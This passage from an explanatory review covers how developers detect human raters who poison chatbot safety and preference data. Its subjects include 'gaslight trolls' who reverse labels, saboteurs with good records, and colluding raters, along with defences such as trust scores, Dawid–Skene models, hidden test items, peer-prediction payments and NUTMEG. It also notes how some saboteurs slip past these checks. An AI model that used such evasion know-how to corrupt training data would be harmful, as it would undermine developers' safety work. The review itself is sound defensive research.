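No method beat plain training against gaslight trolls. One method, which blends each label with the classifier's prediction, matched plain training's 21% error, and the others raised the error to between 28% and 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because there were no correctly labeled examples of hard unsafe messages. Without them, the classifier can't learn that the trolls' labels are wrong, so it may accept those labels and reject honest ones.

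Discarding whole raters gave the worst result, 38%, even though it removed only gaslight trolls' examples and caught 63% of them. Ju and colleagues do not explain why. Of the six types, gaslight trolls most resemble the saboteur in the third view, who chooses a subject on which few honest people have given an opinion.

### Weighing a label against the rater's record

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which gives each label a trust score:

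score = *a* × *f*(*x*) + (1 − *a*) × *g*(the rater's other examples)

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability that the classifier gives to the label the rater chose, and *g* is the average of *f* over the rater's other examples. The developer chooses *a*, which sets how much the label itself counts, and removes labels that score below a cut-off.

Suppose two raters give the same odd label, with an *f* of 0.4, and *a* is 0.5. If the first rater's record is 0.9, the score is 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65. If the second rater's record is 0.3, it is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. With a cut-off of 0.5, the developer keeps the first rater's label and removes the second's. When *a* is 1, the record has no effect, and when *a* is 0, only the record counts. (Ju and colleagues write that *a* = 0 gives the method that judges each label separately, but by their own formula that happens at *a* = 1.)

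This score penalizes occasional dissent only lightly. A rater with a record of 0.9 can give a label with an *f* of only 0.2 and still score 0.55. The minority of one would therefore keep their labels if distressed users are a small part of the work and the rater agrees with other people about everything else. So would the joker with the same labels and a saboteur who has built up a good record. But a rater who sincerely disagrees with the crowd on most subjects will have a poor record and lose nearly all their labels, even though on the fourth view such steady disagreement is a sign of a real opinion.

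### What happened with real users

Ju and colleagues then tried the soft score on the BlenderBot 3 messages that crowdworkers had judged. These came without ratings from the users, so they scored each message with an existing safety classifier and combined that score with the average score of the same user's other messages. For various values of *a*, the combined score found poor messages better than scoring each message separately. This suggests that people who send one bad message tend to send more, but it doesn't show the same for people who give false ratings.

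In a follow-up that used real ratings, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to BlenderBot 3's messages. They then removed users whose reactions disagreed too often with the model's predictions and retrained it, and its accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0%. That gain is much smaller than in SafetyMix, either because few users gave false ratings or because the method missed many who did.

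Xu and colleagues also compared users' ratings with crowdworkers' opinions of the same messages. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary. About a quarter of conversations met this definition.

| Bot messages that users had | Crowdworkers judged good, ordinary conversations | Crowdworkers judged good, adversarial conversations |
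|---|---|---|
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Not rated | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Marked nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Marked off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Marked inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

Crowdworkers did not prefer the messages that people in adversarial conversations disliked, as they would have if those people had mostly been reversing their ratings. Likes were somewhat less informative in adversarial conversations than in ordinary ones, but complaints that a message was off topic or nonsensical were at least as reliable. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of this feedback was genuine. A developer who discarded the ratings of everyone who was rude to the bot would have lost many honest ones.

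### Dawid–Skene: learning how each rater errs

The SafetyMix methods compare each rater with a classifier trained on the crowd's answers, so they fail if most of the crowd is lying. An older approach estimates each rater's habits. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to combine clinicians' conflicting records of the same patients when nobody knew the true answers. It starts by guessing the right answers, for example by majority vote. It then estimates how often each rater gives each answer, depending on which answer is right. It uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. Statisticians call this a latent class model because each item belongs to a hidden, or latent, class that has to be inferred from the raters' answers.

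Someone who is nearly always wrong is useful to such a model. Suppose five people judge whether a message is safe, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. One person is right 90% of the time and says "unsafe". The other four are right only 10% of the time and say "safe". A majority vote would label the message safe. But when someone who is wrong nine times in ten says "safe", the odds are nine to one that the message is unsafe. If the raters err independently, all five answers are evidence that the message is unsafe, with combined odds of 9⁵, or about 59,000 to one. A person who is right half the time provides no information.

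Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, tested this idea on the same kind of safety labels as SafetyMix. The messages were real, but Ilagan simulated all the raters. Each of 200 messages went to five raters from a pool of 50, and either half or 90% of the pool were trolls. "Diligent" trolls reversed 80% or 95% of their labels, and "lazy" trolls picked the same share of their labels at random. Honest raters made mistakes 5% of the time.

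The latent class model recovered the correct labels with high accuracy when 90% of the raters were diligent trolls who reversed 95% of their labels. A majority vote in that crowd would be right on only about 2% of messages. The model was highly inaccurate, and sometimes did worse than majority voting, when 90% were lazy trolls who answered almost entirely at random. With only five honest people in the pool, about 58% of messages would have no honest rater, and random answers don't help identify the correct label.

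#### Which camp is telling the truth?

The labels alone can't show which group of raters is lying, because the model fits the data equally well if "safe" is swapped with "unsafe" and honest raters with trolls. Ilagan resolves this by assuming that most messages are safe and treating the larger group of messages as the safe one. This assumption is reasonable for a decent chatbot's replies to ordinary users, but it could reverse every label in red-teaming data, where most messages may be unsafe.

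The assumption doesn't help with preference comparisons either. If the developer shuffles the two replies, the better one is on the left about half the time, so neither answer is more common. The developer would need some pairs with known answers to tell the two groups apart.

The model also needs several people to judge the same item, but preference datasets often have one rater per pair. Ilagan's design takes five times as many labels as asking one person about each message, and it may require showing one user's conversation to others. It can't use people who give the same answer every time, like SafetyMix's safe and unsafe trolls. Ilagan had too little computing power to compare it directly with Ju and colleagues' methods.

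The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each item has one right answer, so it can't distinguish a sincere rater who nearly always disagrees with the others from a troll who consistently gives wrong answers. It reverses the dissenter's labels and counts them as strong evidence for the majority's opinion. If the dissenter disagrees only about distressed users, the model will still estimate that they are fairly reliable, but the other raters will outvote them on that subject.

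### Using a stronger and a weaker model

Developers can't ask ordinary chatbot users to judge one another's conversations or to rate the same reply twice. But ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025) propose in *Users as Annotators* to take the two replies from models of different quality, then check how often each user prefers the stronger model's reply.

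Let *μ* be the share of comparisons in which people who are paying attention prefer the stronger model, and let *η* be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. Then

chance of choosing the stronger model = 1/2 + *η*(*μ* − 1/2)

If *μ* is 0.74, a fully attentive user should choose the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user clicking at random about 25 times. The calculation doesn't use the text of the prompts or replies.

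The clicks alone are ambiguous in the same way as in Ilagan's model. If users choose the stronger model 60% of the time, they may all be paying full attention to two similar models (*μ* = 0.6, *η* = 1), or one model may be better every time while users barely pay attention (*μ* = 1, *η* = 0.2). Cai and Li suggest having staff judge a few dozen comparisons to estimate *μ*.

The method was tested on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to make the attentive choices. Removing the 20% of users who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both replies in a comparison came from the same model, removing users made no difference, because it was impossible to tell from users' choices who was paying attention.

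The simulated users were either careful or careless, and the formula doesn't account for someone who deliberately picks the worse reply. Such a person would look like a random clicker, and the developer would remove them. The same would happen to someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style, perhaps because its replies are shorter. A lone dissenter would be safe only if they disagreed with other people too rarely to affect their overall preference for the stronger model. Cai and Li also assume that everyone asks about similar things, but a model that is better overall may be no better at what a particular user asks about. They suggest grouping prompts by subject to relax this assumption.

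### Hidden test items and repeated items

A developer who pays raters can plant test questions among their tasks. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that a good test question has a clear answer and looks like the rest of the work. To find such questions, they score a set of comparisons with a reward model and choose those where the model is most certain which reply people prefer. Among the tenth of comparisons where the model was most certain, its choice matched the human label over 90% of the time on most of six datasets. They also suggest having experts review the chosen questions.

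They then hired 90 people through Prolific and gave them either these hidden test items or obvious ones that told them which answer to select. In each group, they compared people who got every test item right with those who got at least one wrong. The gap in accuracy on the other questions was larger when the test items were hidden. That fits the earlier finding that many careless people can follow an explicit instruction. The sample was small, though, and the study measured accuracy on questions with an expected answer, so it provides little evidence about matters of taste.

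A lone dissenter could pass if the test items are about things on which they agree with everyone else. But a reward model may make predictions with high confidence even on matters of taste. If it has learned that warm replies always beat blunt ones, it could select the panicking speaker as a test item, and the dissenter would fail for answering honestly. An expert who reviews the items should look for this. The joker would fail too, but a saboteur who targets a single subject would probably pass.

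Repeated items can test a rater without a right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares them with having an expert check the rater's work. On three of four preference datasets, even an expert who knew what share of people would prefer each reply would have to check between 100 and 500 labels per rater to tell a fully attentive rater from one who sometimes guesses. It takes that many because most of the pairs were close calls, where disagreeing with an expert proves little.

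A rater takes a share *η* of items seriously, and even a careful rater is effectively guessing on a share *δ* of those. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then 1/2 + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2. If *δ* is 0.2, a fully attentive rater repeats 90% of their answers, and one who takes only 80% of items seriously and guesses on the rest repeats 82%. Over 100 repeats, the expected difference between them is only eight answers, and chance alone will often move either score by three or four.

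The minority of one would pass a repeat test but so, as noted earlier, would a consistent joker.

#### Paying for good scores

Both papers also consider how to pay people according to these tests. A simple scheme pays a bonus to anyone who reaches a pass mark. A worker who knows roughly where the pass mark is can ease off until they are just above it, and more test items make this safer. Extra items therefore help less than they would if effort were fixed. In both papers' mathematical model, the gap between what the developer gets and what it could get by observing effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of test items. Going from 25 items to 100 reduces the gap by a factor of about 2.4. If pay rises steadily with the score instead, the same increase reduces the gap by a factor of four.

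The model assumes that raters want money and dislike effort, which describes satisficers and payment-seekers well but not strategic raters. *How Humans Help LLMs* contrasts its approach with a 2024 model by Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan, in which raters misreport their preferences to pull the result their way and the developer tries to learn over time which rater is most accurate. Even that approach needs some way to judge accuracy, and there is none when the preference is disputed.

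### Paying people according to other people's answers

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. The developer pays each person according to how their answers relate to other people's. If the developer simply pays for agreement, a rater who expects most people to prefer the warm reply has a reason to choose it, even if they prefer the other one.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment for preference comparisons that uses a third reply. Suppose there is also a plain reply to the panicking speaker. One rater compares warm with blunt, a second compares plain with blunt, and a third compares plain with warm. Write +1 if a rater chooses the first reply named in their pair and −1 if they choose the other. The first rater then earns

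(own answer × second rater's answer) − (own answer × third rater's answer)

The idea is that a rater who prefers the warm reply to the blunt one should expect the plain reply to do better against blunt than against warm. Suppose 65% of people prefer plain to blunt, and 40% prefer plain to warm. If choosing plain counts as +1 and choosing the other reply counts as −1, the second rater, who compares plain with blunt, averages +0.30, and the third, who compares plain with warm, averages −0.20. A rater who picks warm over blunt earns the second rater's answer minus the third's, which averages 0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50. Picking blunt earns −0.50 on average, and clicking at random averages zero.

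The proof that honesty pays depends on what raters believe about one another. It treats each person's preference as a noisy reading of a ranking that everyone shares, so a rater who likes the blunt reply has some reason to think that others will like it too. The lone dissenter knows that the others disagree, and would lose 0.50 by being honest and gain 0.50 by lying. The payment would therefore reward them for hiding their opinion, and the developer would never learn of it.

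*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends peer prediction to raters who rank several replies. A rater gains a point for every pair of replies they order the same way as another rater, and loses a point for every pair they order differently. If one person ranks three replies in the order warm, plain, blunt and another ranks them warm, blunt, plain, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each earns one point.

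Under this scheme, honesty gives a rater a higher average score than dishonesty and at least as good a chance of reaching any given score. The second guarantee matters because a worker may care more about staying above the score needed for rehiring than about the average. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, had found that no existing peer prediction method naturally offered this stronger guarantee without strong assumptions. The 2026 scheme also assumes that another rater is more likely to agree than disagree with you about every pair. As in *Carrot and Stick*, that assumption fails for a rater whose view nobody else shares.

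Raters could also collude, for instance by always ranking the first reply highest. Shuffling and rewording the replies for each person prevents this. But raters could still all reverse their rankings and be paid exactly as much as for honest ones, because the payments, like Ilagan's data, can't show which camp is right.

The researchers tested both schemes on existing or simulated preferences, including a dataset of people's favorite kinds of sushi, but did not pay raters under the schemes and observe how they behaved. Payment also gives little reason to be honest if a rater is a volunteer answering for fun, or a saboteur who cares more about the finished model than about a few dollars.

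### Allowing each group its own right answer

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to separate unreliable raters from groups that really disagree. Their model resembles Dawid–Skene, but it allows each group of raters to have its own right answer for each item. A rater either gives their group's answer or "spams", which here covers mistakes as well as deliberate false answers. The model estimates each group's answers and each person's spam rate together. If most older raters call a message rude and most younger ones don't, it can keep both answers and still assign a high spam rate to an older rater who clicks at random.

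The researchers first tested this on 150 simulated raters, 20% of whom belonged to a minority group, with five labels per item. Methods that allow only one right answer became worse at recovering the minority's opinions as the two groups disagreed more often, while NUTMEG remained accurate for both groups. Its estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that allows only one right answer per item. A developer using MACE could therefore mistake reliable dissenters for unreliable raters.

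Recovering a small group's answers takes far more labels. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough to recover its answers with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough to match that. With a 10% minority and five labels per item, about 59% of items would have no minority rater, so the model would have to infer the minority's answers from other items. Ivey and colleagues recommend ensuring that each group labels enough items instead of just collecting more labels overall.

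NUTMEG was also tested on real ratings, with raters grouped by characteristics such as age, race and education. For politeness, classifiers trained on its labels predicted each group's ratings better than classifiers trained on labels from the alternatives. For offensiveness, the difference wasn't significant. Most of the messages rated for offensiveness were highly subjective in ways the groups didn't capture, such as encouragement that contained swear words, or unkind remarks that might have been sarcastic.

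NUTMEG protects minorities that the developer has already identified. A lone dissenter belongs to some larger group, such as women over 60, and if the rest of that group prefers warm replies, the model will treat the dissenter's different preference as spam. Putting the dissenter in a group of their own would not solve this, because the group's right answer would be whatever that person said. The model could never classify them as unreliable, and a joker placed in a group of one would get the same protection.

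Developers who don't know their raters' backgrounds could group raters by how they answer, an option that Ivey and colleagues mentioned but did not test. But twenty people who share a joke also answer alike, and the model could treat them as a community with its own values and preserve their opinion. To find out whether they are such a community, somebody would have to ask them why they answered as they did.
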